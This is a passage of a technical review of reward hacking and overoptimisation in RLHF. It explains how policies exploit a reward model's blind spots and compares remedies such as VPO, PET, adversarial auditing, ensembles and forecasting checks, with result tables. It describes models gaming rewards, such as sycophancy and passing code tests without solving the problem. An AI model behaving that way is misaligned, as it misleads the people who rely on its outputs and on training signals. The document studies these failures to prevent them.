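| 1,000,000 | 42% | 0.17 |
| Exact π* | 58% | −0.45 |

The reward model, β and π_ref are the same in every row. Up to about 1,000 draws, better sampling improves the responses because it finds more of the good ones. Beyond that, it begins to find the spurious ones. Khalaf and colleagues did not run this test on real models, since they chose the temperature that gave the highest gold reward for each N. That choice avoided much of the decline, but it requires gold scores.

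Better sampling is not always harmful. Hwang and colleagues got better results from Monte Carlo sampling as they used more computation, with rewards supplied by the task environments. Success in a simulated shop is much harder to overrate than the quality of an answer scored by a learned preference model. The contrast with experiments that use learned preference models fits the prediction, though the two kinds of experiment differ in many other ways.

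*Sample, Don't Search* proposes running a Markov chain over responses to sample from π*, then choosing an answer from the whole sequence of samples. For questions with a single final answer, this amounts to a majority vote. Voting would remove a spurious answer with 10% probability under π*, but it would almost always select one with 58% probability. Voting therefore protects against errors in the score only when spurious answers have little probability under π*.

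Softer selection brings limited benefits in robotics too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests robot-control models that propose 75 candidate actions for a learned verifier to score. Moderately soft selection raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8% without steering. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best for every type of verifier error.

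*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives more direct evidence about where the reward model's errors lie. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, treats large prediction errors as a sign that a response is unfamiliar, and subtracts a corresponding penalty from the score. Ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined as N grew, but the penalised version kept improving. This suggests that most of the reward model's harmful errors were on unfamiliar responses, since the penalty should have done little good otherwise.

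### Narrow policies and narrow targets

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's responses less varied, a change known as mode collapse. A mode is a separate region of high probability. Mode collapse would support the comparison with an unconverged sampler if it happens because training reaches only part of π*.

The divergence that training minimises, KL(π ‖ π*), makes such partial coverage cheap. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact formula for a target made of separate regions. If a policy Q stays inside region j, where the target puts a share w_j of its probability, then

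KL(Q ‖ target) = KL(Q ‖ target within region j) − ln w_j.

In the worked example at β = 0.5, a policy confined to the spurious region would have a divergence of 0.54 nats, and one confined to the good region 1.03 nats. A network that could represent only one region would therefore score best on the training objective by producing only spurious responses. But training that starts at π_ref samples good responses far more often, so it may settle on those instead. A preference for few modes can therefore hide a spurious region or make the policy produce only spurious responses, depending on which region training finds first.

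The opposite divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), heavily penalises a policy that omits part of the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that minimising it directly would require samples from π*, which are too hard to obtain, so the paper approximates it within groups of sampled responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a benefit of the usual direction is that reinforcement learning can shift one mode towards the target and leave older knowledge undisturbed. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the mode-covering divergence from its training examples, can pull probability away from what a model already knew.

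However, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that the target π* may itself be narrow. With a low β, π* can concentrate on responses that score only slightly higher than the rest. If two correct answers earn the same reward and one is 100 times rarer than the other under π_ref, it stays 100 times rarer under π*. Even a perfect sampler would return few kinds of response in these cases.

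*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to disagree. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because π* gives every response some probability if π_ref does. The formula does guarantee this, but the probability can be negligible. In the worked example at β = 0.1, π* would produce an ordinary response about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

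A loss of variety therefore does not by itself show that training stopped short of π*. More accurate sampling should restore variety if the search is at fault, but not if π* itself is narrow.

Researchers have proposed remedies for both. *SAGE* (2026) encourages a policy to explore reasoning that π_ref rarely produces, because ordinary training mostly sharpens what is already common. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al.) rescales the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. The formula for π* shows how this can work. If two answers have the same reward but one is 100 times more likely under π_ref, lowering that answer's reward by 4.6β makes the two equally likely under π*.

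SAGE uses rewards that a program can verify, so an unusual solution that earns the reward is usually a real solution. With a learned reward model, the same methods would also help the policy find rare responses that the model overrates. Rescaling could give a spurious region as much probability as a good one at values of β where the spurious region would otherwise be too rare to do harm.

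## Retraining the reward model on what the policy finds

When a policy finds a response that the reward model overrates, it gives developers an example of the reward model's error. An energy-based model would learn from that example, because maximum-likelihood training raises the energy of the model's own samples. Ordinary preference training has no step that lowers the scores of the policy's responses, but an extra loss term adds one.

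### Adding the partition function to the loss

The highest value that any policy can reach on the penalised objective is β·ln Z(x), so a reward model with a badly overrated region tends to have a large β·ln Z. Suppose that training minimises

−ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) + α·β·ln Z(x),

averaged over the labelled pairs, where α sets the weight of the new term. Since Z is the sum of π_ref·exp(r/β) over all responses, the derivative of β·ln Z with respect to the reward model's weights θ is

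(β/Z)·Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)·(1/β)·∂r(x,y)/∂θ = Σ π*(y|x)·∂r(x,y)/∂θ.

The two factors of β cancel, so the new term contributes α times the average reward gradient over responses drawn from the optimal policy π*. A training step against this gradient lowers the scores of those responses, with more weight on the ones π* produces more often.

In the earlier example with a one-in-a-million spurious response, π* produces that response 58% of the time at β = 0.5. So 58% of the downward push falls on a response that the preference data probably missed.

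The average requires samples from π*, but developers only have samples from the policy they have trained. If that policy never reached the spurious region, its samples do nothing to correct the reward model there.

### Why the penalty needs a baseline

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt leaves the preference loss unchanged but raises β·ln Z by c. Training could therefore reduce the combined loss without limit by lowering all the prompt's scores together, without changing any preference or the optimal policy.

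Subtracting the average score under a fixed baseline policy π_b removes this freedom. The penalty becomes

α·(β·ln Z(x) − E[r(x,y)] over responses drawn from π_b),

and its gradient is α times the average reward gradient under π* minus the average under π_b. Training now lowers the scores of responses that π* produces more often than the baseline does, and raises the scores of those it produces less often. Substituting r = β·ln(π*/π_ref) + β·ln Z shows that the expression in brackets equals

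β·KL(π_b ‖ π*) − β·KL(π_b ‖ π_ref).

Only the first part depends on the reward model. Minimising that part trains π* by maximum likelihood on the baseline's responses. If the baseline is π_ref, the penalty is β·KL(π_ref ‖ π*), which keeps the optimal policy at π_ref except where fitting the labels moves it away.

In the same example, suppose labellers compare only good responses with ordinary ones, their choices match the true two-point lead, and each kind of response has its own score. The next table shows where training settles at β = 0.5 with π_ref as the baseline. Scores are relative to the ordinary response.

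| α | Score of good responses | Score of spurious responses | Share of good responses under π* | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8 (never corrected) | 36% | −0.45 |
| 0.01 | 1.93 | 0.87 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 0.55 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 31% | 0.62 |

A perfect reward model would give a mean true reward of 1.72. Any positive α eventually returns the spurious response to its reference probability of one in a million, because no label offsets the penalty there. A large α also removes much of the real preference for good responses.

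### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method, VPO, on this penalty. VPO fixes the zero point by considering only reward functions whose average score is zero under a "calibration policy", which serves as the baseline. Dai and Du point out that VPO's extra term is the expected log-partition function of the energy-based policy.

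The sign of the term depends on whether developers can collect more labels. With a fixed dataset, VPO adds the term to the loss, which makes the reward model pessimistic. If new labels are available, VPO subtracts it, so untested responses get higher scores, the policy generates them, and labellers judge them.

Like DPO, VPO can train the policy without a separate reward model. For a fixed dataset, the loss is the DPO loss plus

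−α·β·E[ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from the calibration policy.

(Two intermediate lines in the paper omit β before ln Z, but the final formula is correct.) This version needs no samples from π*. A language model's probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of the baseline's responses takes probability from all the others, including those nobody has sampled.

In an earlier example, two policies had the same DPO loss, but one gave an unlabelled response C a probability of 1% and the other gave it 89%. With π_ref as the calibration policy, the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 0.55 nats for the first policy and 2.68 nats for the second, so the first has the lower VPO loss.

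Mei and colleagues prove that VPO chooses the policy that does best when each policy is judged by the reward model least favorable to it, among those that explain the comparisons about equally well. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and the data cover the best policy well, VPO's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof sets the penalty's weight to 1/√N per comparison, or 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons.

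The experiments are less informative about blind spots. In simulated problems with 10 or 50 possible answers, VPO came closer to the best policy than plain maximum likelihood. It also performed well against DPO on multiple-choice science questions. But the training data for those questions paired each correct answer with every wrong one, leaving few plausible answers unlabelled.

### Earlier uses in design and imitation

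Engineers have met the same problem in offline design optimisation, where they train a neural network on a fixed set of designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, to predict their measured performance. Searching for the highest predicted performance then tends to find designs whose performance the network overestimates.

Conservative objective models, which Trabucco, Kumar, Geng and Levine proposed in 2021, address this during training. The method starts from designs in the dataset and changes them step by step to raise the network's prediction. It then trains the network to predict lower values for the altered designs and higher values for the originals, while still fitting the measurements. Like contrastive divergence, the search starts at the data and takes a limited number of steps, so it may miss errors far from the data.

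The gradient also appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. As Dai and Du explain, the maximum-entropy version raises the reward for the expert's actions and lowers it for the actions the current reward would produce. Each exact update requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem. Guided cost learning, a later method, avoids this by improving one policy alongside the reward and reweighting its samples. Methods for language models make similar compromises, and must also decide which of the policy's samples are actually bad.

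### Fresh labels on the policy's responses

The most direct way to decide is to ask people. In iterated RLHF, developers have the latest policy write new pairs of responses, collect preferences between them, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each. The gold scorer had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the main reward models 70 million. The KL weight β was only 0.0001, so the penalty did little to restrain the policy.

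In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round's optimisation restarted from the original fine-tuned model. Training the reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best.

The pooled reward model was trained on four times as many comparisons as the first one, which would reduce overoptimisation wherever the responses came from. The reward model trained only on the newest round is a better test of the blind-spot account. It was trained on no more comparisons than the first reward model, yet it also prevented the collapse. This suggests that labels on the policy's own responses help more than the same number of labels on the original model's responses, as one would expect if the worst errors lay outside the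 original data.

The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

Part of the difficulty may be that both responses in a new pair come from the same policy. In the running example, about 490 of 1,000 pairs drawn from π* compare a spurious response with a non-spurious one at β = 0.5, but only 61 do at β = 0.4 and fewer than one does at β = 0.3. If the policy collapsed completely into the spurious region, labellers would compare spurious responses only with one another, and their choices would not show that the whole region is bad. Pairing each new response with one from π_ref would avoid this.

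A better reward model also doesn't necessarily repair a damaged policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous policy, it overoptimised in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its responses had become less varied, so further training had little to select from. When they instead started each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies, results improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

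### Pessimistic fine-tuning with best-of-N

New labels cost money, so Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use the policy's samples without labelling them. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

E[r] under best-of-n − E[r] under π_ref + w·(preference loss),

where best-of-n uses the current reward model to pick from n responses, and w is the weight of the preference loss. This is the penalty derived above, with best-of-n in place of π* and π_ref as the baseline. Best-of-n needs no training of its own, so the reward model never has to wait for a policy to catch up. The experiments used n = 64 in most cases and gave the preference loss ten times the weight of the penalty.

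The table shows results on summarising Reddit posts, with policy and reward models of one billion parameters. The win rates are how often a larger language model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| Reward used by PPO | Win rate with a KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without one | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

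PET almost entirely prevented the collapse seen when PPO had no KL penalty, but its best result was only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary reward achieved with a KL penalty. Combining PET with the KL penalty gave a lower win rate than using either alone, which suggests that together they constrained training too much.

PET worked surprisingly far from the reference policy. Its negative samples came from best-of-64, which has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from π_ref, whereas the PPO policy that later relied on the corrected scores ended up 114 nats away. Perhaps the corrections generalised to distant responses, or the remaining errors did little harm along the path PPO took. The paper's guarantee doesn't settle this, because it applies only to best-of-n policies that the data cover well.

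PET also raised the win rate of best-of-n sampling, from 28.4% to 38.2% at n = 16 but only from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128. On a task of writing positive film reviews, PPO with PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty. The scorer for this task had also supplied the preference labels, so these scores are the true reward.

### Searching for exploits

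A policy trained specifically to exploit the reward model should find more of its errors than best-of-64 does. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains such a policy against a frozen reward model while training a second network, the auditor, to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal representation of each response. Final policy training then multiplies the reward by a factor that approaches zero when the auditor rates a response as a likely exploit.

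To find exploits, Beigi and colleagues select responses that outscore the labellers' preferred answer but differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way. The second condition is needed because some high-scoring responses are simply good. To measure how unusual the difference is, they compare the direction from the rejected answer to the response with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, both in the reward model's internal representation.

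They compared the auditor with two ways of retraining the reward model. One used the responses their own exploiting policy had found. The other, Adv-RM (2025), looks for high-scoring responses on which several reward models disagree. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means passing a program's tests without solving the problem.

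| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO with the ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Both forms of retraining reduced the exploits but lowered helpfulness by 6 to 9 points, while the auditor lowered it by less than one. This is consistent with the concern that retraining on negatives also lowers the scores of good responses. However, the auditor also learned from good examples that the researchers had checked against task-specific measures of quality, so the comparison is not purely between filtering and retraining.

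Multiplying the reward also has a drawback, because the effect depends on where zero is set. Multiplying a negative score by a number near zero raises it, and the preference data do not determine the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward.

### Adapting the scorer without new labels

Other methods update the scorer during policy training but don't treat all of the policy's samples as negatives. R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations that the policy computes for a response. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to rank the highest-scoring response in each group above the lowest-scoring one. It updates only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, which keeps the computation small.

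On held-out comparisons, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% or 78.6%, depending on the policy. In summarisation, the policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the benefit in a dialogue test, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information.

R2M is nevertheless a poor remedy for spurious low-energy regions, at least in principle. If a spurious response has the highest score in its group, R2M labels it the winner and pushes its score up, whereas the ln Z term would push it down. A second part of R2M's loss widens the gaps between scores, which affects the optimal policy in the same way as lowering β. Updating the scoring layer on such labels without the hidden states cut the summarisation win rate to 66.9%, well below the result with a frozen reward model.

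*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* instead adjusts the reward model's scores after training. A small network learns which scores are plausible for each internal representation, using slightly altered scores as negative samples. Its energy is defined over reward values rather than responses. For a new response, the system moves the original score step by step towards the most plausible value.

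This refinement adds less than 3% to the reward model's size. It improved accuracy on safety-related comparisons by up to 5.97% and delayed reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Some of the protection may come from limiting the starting score. If the original score is outside the range from −2 to 2, the adjustment starts from a random value inside that range, so a score of 8 would lose its direct influence. But the method never searches for overrated responses. It learns from the original reward model's scores, after discarding the roughly 25% of pairs that the model ranked wrongly, so a confident error on an unfamiliar response could pass through unchanged.

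### Co-evolving rewards for video

In video generation, a policy can exploit its scorer's errors even faster. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that score a video while it is still a noisy internal representation, which avoids the computation needed to produce the full images. Gradients from the score flow directly into the generator, which speeds up the exploitation. With a frozen reward model and no other restraint, videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100, while the score stayed near its maximum.

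Adding a loss that kept the generator close to real videos slowed the damage. Over 1,000 updates, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. The generated videos formed a separate cluster in the reward model's feature space, and halfway through training they scored higher on average than real videos. This is unusually direct evidence that a policy had moved into a region the reward model's training data did not cover.

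CoRe, the proposed remedy, retrains the scoring layers for ten steps before each generator update. Each step trains the scorer to rank a preferred real video above both a less-preferred real video and a freshly generated one. Su and colleagues include the less-preferred video because a scorer trained only to separate real videos from generated ones might learn to recognise harmless artefacts instead of judging quality.

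The generator stops receiving a reward signal once its video scores as high as the matching real one, which happened on 44% of its updates. Another term keeps the internal features of generated videos close to those of preferred real videos. Without these two restraints, continually retraining the reward model still failed. The average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 83.6, then fell to 73.4 as the videos became almost still. With the restraints, the paper reports an average of 84.1.

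The evidence for lasting stability is weak. The paper describes only 100 further generator updates after a shared warm start, far fewer than the failed runs received in total. Two runs in its appendix with the full set of restraints average only 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original model. CoRe may have prevented the collapse without improving overall quality.

### Good responses among the negatives

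Unlabelled negatives may include responses that are better than anything in the preference data. A penalty that lowers their scores would then stop the policy from learning something useful.

The derivation gives only a partial answer, because the penalty's severity depends on the baseline. With π_ref as the baseline and a separate score for each response, an unlabelled response settles at its reference probability. The policy can't benefit from producing it more often, but the penalty doesn't remove it. If the baseline contains only the labellers' preferred answers, the penalty keeps pushing down every other response.

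The harm from the penalty also depends on how common the response is. Suppose that an unlabelled kind of response has a true reward of 3 in the running example. If it makes up 1% of what π_ref writes, a perfect reward model at β = 0.5 would raise its share to 39%, so leaving it at 1% misses a substantial improvement. If π_ref produces it once in a million responses, even a perfect reward model would raise its share only to 0.006%. Except for responses with extremely high true rewards, the penalty is therefore harmful mainly when the response is common enough for developers to find and label.

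In a network, lowering one score also lowers the scores of similar responses, so the real damage can be greater. Probable examples are the lower win rate when PET was combined with a KL penalty and the loss of helpfulness after retraining on exploits. CoRe limits the generator by design, since a generated video gets no extra reward for scoring above its real counterpart. Of these remedies, only fresh labels can show that a new response is better than the old ones.

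### Chasing a moving policy

Training the scorer and the policy against each other can also make both unstable. Suppose two unlabelled responses are equally likely under the baseline, and the policy begins to favour one. The scorer's penalty lowers that response's score, the policy moves to the other response, and the penalty then lowers that one's score too. Without a KL penalty, the scorer and policy can cycle indefinitely, and updates of a fixed size can make the swings grow. Persistent Markov chains had a similar problem when their samples all changed from sevens to nines between updates.

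A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards an even split, so the swings die out if the steps are small enough. This agrees with VPO's theory, in which the combined objective has a stable solution that neither the reward nor the policy can improve on alone. But that result assumes both are freely adjustable functions, and it is not guaranteed for neural networks. In the unrestrained video runs, for example, motion first increased and then fell until the videos were almost still.

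Researchers have several ways to slow the cycle of exploitation and retraining. PET replaces the learning policy with best-of-n sampling, and CoRe updates the scorer ten times for each generator update. Pooling data from all rounds of iterated RLHF keeps old errors from returning when the reward model trains on new ones. The auditing method stores past exploits for the same purpose and trains the exploiting policy against a slowly changing copy of the auditor.

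PET and the auditing method also freeze the scorer before the final policy training, which gives the policy a fixed target again. If that training goes further than the search that produced the negatives, the policy can reach errors that the search missed, and the frozen scorer can't correct them.

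## Finding blind spots before the policy does

The takeover condition depends on how much the reward model overrates a kind of response and how rare that response is under π_ref. Developers can estimate both before training the policy if the response appears in their samples. A few tests forecast failures this way, but most detect a failure only after the policy has begun to produce it.

### Why held-out accuracy is a weak guide

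Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons it ranks correctly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared 25 reward models for each task and size. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. On held-out summaries, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different summaries best out of 16 more than half the time, and each gave the other's top-ranked summaries noticeably lower scores.

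*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, policy-gradient training improves the policy very slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually writes. Small gaps between scores also keep the optimal policy close to π_ref, just as a high β does.

To test this, they trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, with a larger model as the true reward. They also built a scorer that ranked responses perfectly but left only small gaps between their scores.

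| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scorer raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, because one of the few scorers was deliberately made accurate but slow to raise the true reward. Reward hacking tended to follow when a scorer did well on the dataset's responses and poorly on the policy's own, which is a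 more useful finding for predicting it.

Neither measure would reveal a rare error. The one-in-a-million spurious response in the running example adds 0.00006 to a score variance of 0.36 and lowers accuracy on random pairs by about two in a million.

### Scoring the initial policy's failures

The best evidence for a forecast comes from robotics. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained robot policies against Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of a task. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. When the simulator's record of task completion served as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

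Both of the usual checks had passed. Success was rising, and a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But about five in six of those failures were attempts that achieved little, which Robometer easily distinguished from successes. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, a success scored higher only 54% of the time.

The exponential formula explains why both outcomes grew. When β is large, increasing 1/β by a small amount δ multiplies an outcome's share by about

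1 + δ·(mean score of that outcome − mean score of all outcomes).

Before training, the mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Optimisation therefore favours wrong-drawer failures as well as successes, even though successes score slightly higher. At a low β, the highest scores matter more than the averages, and some of the more strongly optimised policies in the same study shifted from successes to wrong-drawer failures.

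Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that requires only 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy. On a second task, stacking a red cube, they predicted which of three arrangements of cubes would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

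This is a real forecast, but the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts. The result therefore supports the exponential formula more than the idea that hacks lie in regions π_ref rarely visits. Robometer's training data may still have lacked such examples, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding them. Forecasting this way also requires someone to name the failure in advance and judge which outcomes it would replace. Failures were compared with all attempts in the drawer task, but with correct stacks in the stacking task. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 512 has only a 5% chance of including it.

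*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that judge whether answers are correct. It measures how often the judge wrongly accepts each of 14 kinds of empty answer, such as "Thought process:", and how often the starting policy writes them. Under a pass-or-fail reward, π* favours all accepted answers equally, so it is natural to compare the kinds by the product of these two rates. About 4,000 samples, or 5% of the responses in one training run, were enough to find every kind that could win. But the researchers had planted these answers in up to 4% of the policy's fine-tuning examples, so the result is weak evidence about very rare ones.

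*SimHack* (2026) argues that examining the initial policy is not enough, because a policy that seldom hacks at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. It learns from earlier training runs how hacking develops, then predicts when hacking will begin in a new run. This is compatible with using the formula for π*, which can indicate whether an outcome will become more likely but not when, because it has no term for training time.

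### Searching harder than training will

A developer can also optimise against the frozen scorer before training the policy, and examine what wins. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for what such a search should find. If r_true is the true reward, then moving from π_ref to π* changes its mean by

Cov(r_true, exp(r/β)/Z),

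where the covariance is over responses from π_ref. With true-reward labels for a sample of those responses, a developer could estimate the effect of optimisation at any β without training anything.

Their experiments forecast the gain in proxy reward but did not test for reward hacking. On summarisation and safety tasks, the estimates usually converged with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though they converged more slowly at low β. Best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Best-of-N is therefore the stronger search for a given divergence, but it does not move as far from π_ref. With N = 10,000 its divergence is at most 8.2 nats, whereas PPO without a KL penalty has gone beyond 100.

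An estimate can be stable and still be wrong. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts in the running example, with β = 0.5. For 99% of the prompts, no spurious response appears and the estimated true reward under π* is about 1.72. Averaging over all the prompts gives about 1.68, but the correct value is −0.45. More prompts would narrow the error bars but would not correct the estimate.

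The same ten million draws contain about ten spurious responses, and these have the highest scores of all. They don't show up in the averages, but the developer would find them by reading the top-scoring responses across all prompts. This works only if people can recognise a bad response when they read it.

Other searches can reach rarer text, like the string Kwa and colleagues found by replacing tokens, but text that rare may not matter in training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that most known reward hacks are meaningful text, so a useful search should maximise r + β·ln π_ref rather than the score alone.

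Training a policy to exploit the scorer comes closer to finding the errors that the final policy would exploit. Beigi and colleagues did this before the final training, and their auditor's success suggests that the search found similar errors, although this evidence is indirect. The errors can also be used to train the scorer. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that this made reward models harder to exploit.

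### Comparing the policy's scores with trusted data

Researchers track the energy gap when training energy-based models. The equivalent for reward models is the mean score of the policy's responses minus the mean score of a trusted set. Unlike the energy gap, this difference should not be zero, because optimisation is meant to make the policy's responses score higher than those from π_ref.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive how large the gap should be. At the optimum, the policy's mean score exceeds that of π_ref by

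β·[KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

In the running example at β = 0.5, the two divergences are 8.03 and 2.32 nats, so the gap is 5.18 points. A gap of the predicted size is consistent with training having reached the optimum, but it is not evidence that the scores are correct, because the identity holds for any reward, even a faulty one.

To look for errors, a developer needs trusted responses about as good as the best the policy could write. Good responses in the example score 2. At β = 0.7, 3% of the policy's responses are spurious, but its mean score is 1.54, so comparing means would not reveal them. Comparing individual scores is more sensitive, because about 30 of every 1,000 responses would score 8, far above anything in the trusted set. The mean true reward at this point is still 1.21, near its peak, so a developer who read those 30 responses could stop optimizing before it fell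 much.

In the failing video run that Su and colleagues described, such a gap had appeared by the halfway point, so it revealed the failure during training but did not predict it. The gap can also be a false alarm, since a policy may learn to write something better than the trusted data.

### Disagreement among scorers

Training several reward models may reveal errors without any trusted responses. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation in best-of-N, even with N = 12,500 and a quarter of the labels flipped. With PPO, both methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding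 a KL weight of 0.01 removed the rest. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Whether an ensemble helps depends on how many of its members make the same error. If one of five reward models scores the spurious response in the running example at 8 and the others correctly score it at −2, the mean is 0 and the error is harmless. If three make the error, the mean is 4, and the spurious response overtakes the good ones once β falls below 0.17. Using the lowest score instead of the mean fails only if all five make the error.

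Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models in an ensemble often share blind spots. Disagreement among their reward models grew during reinforcement learning, especially between those from different pretraining runs. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately also worked better. With the largest reward models, best-of-N summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. But every member of the ensemble rewarded certain hacks. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, and reinforcement learning against the ensemble raised this to roughly 50%. Summaries also doubled in length.

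Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but are overconfident far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. If so, disagreement between members is least reliable in the regions that are most dangerous under the energy-based account. Coste and colleagues, who reported more favourable results, used labels from a gold scorer, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for summaries and dialogue.

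Later work supports the concern about shared errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, optimising its mean score gives the same result as optimising the average reward that its training procedure produces. Averaging cancels independent errors but leaves any shared bias. In the drawer task, a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same mean score of 0.95, so comparing it with Robometer would not have exposed the problem. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing resources an ensemble needs by giving one network three scoring layers, and matched the gold scores of three separate reward models. Since the three layers share nearly everything else, they probably share many errors too.

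Developers can predict some failures by measuring disagreement on best-of-N samples before training. In these experiments, disagreement was used mainly to restrain optimisation, and it did not predict the lists or the long summaries.

### A KL penalty only where scores are doubtful

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a method for training image generators, uses disagreement between scorers to decide which samples incur a KL penalty. For each image, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that the image outscores, under the training reward and under two auxiliary scorers. It penalises the roughly 10% of images that rank much higher under the training reward than under the auxiliary scorers. The method also periodically resets the reference policy to the current one and gives more weight to good images that are unlike the others.

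The two test tasks were writing legible text in an image and following instructions about objects and their positions. HPSv3 is an image-quality scorer that was not used in training.

| Training method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 on the text task | Instruction score | HPSv3 on the instruction task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
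| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

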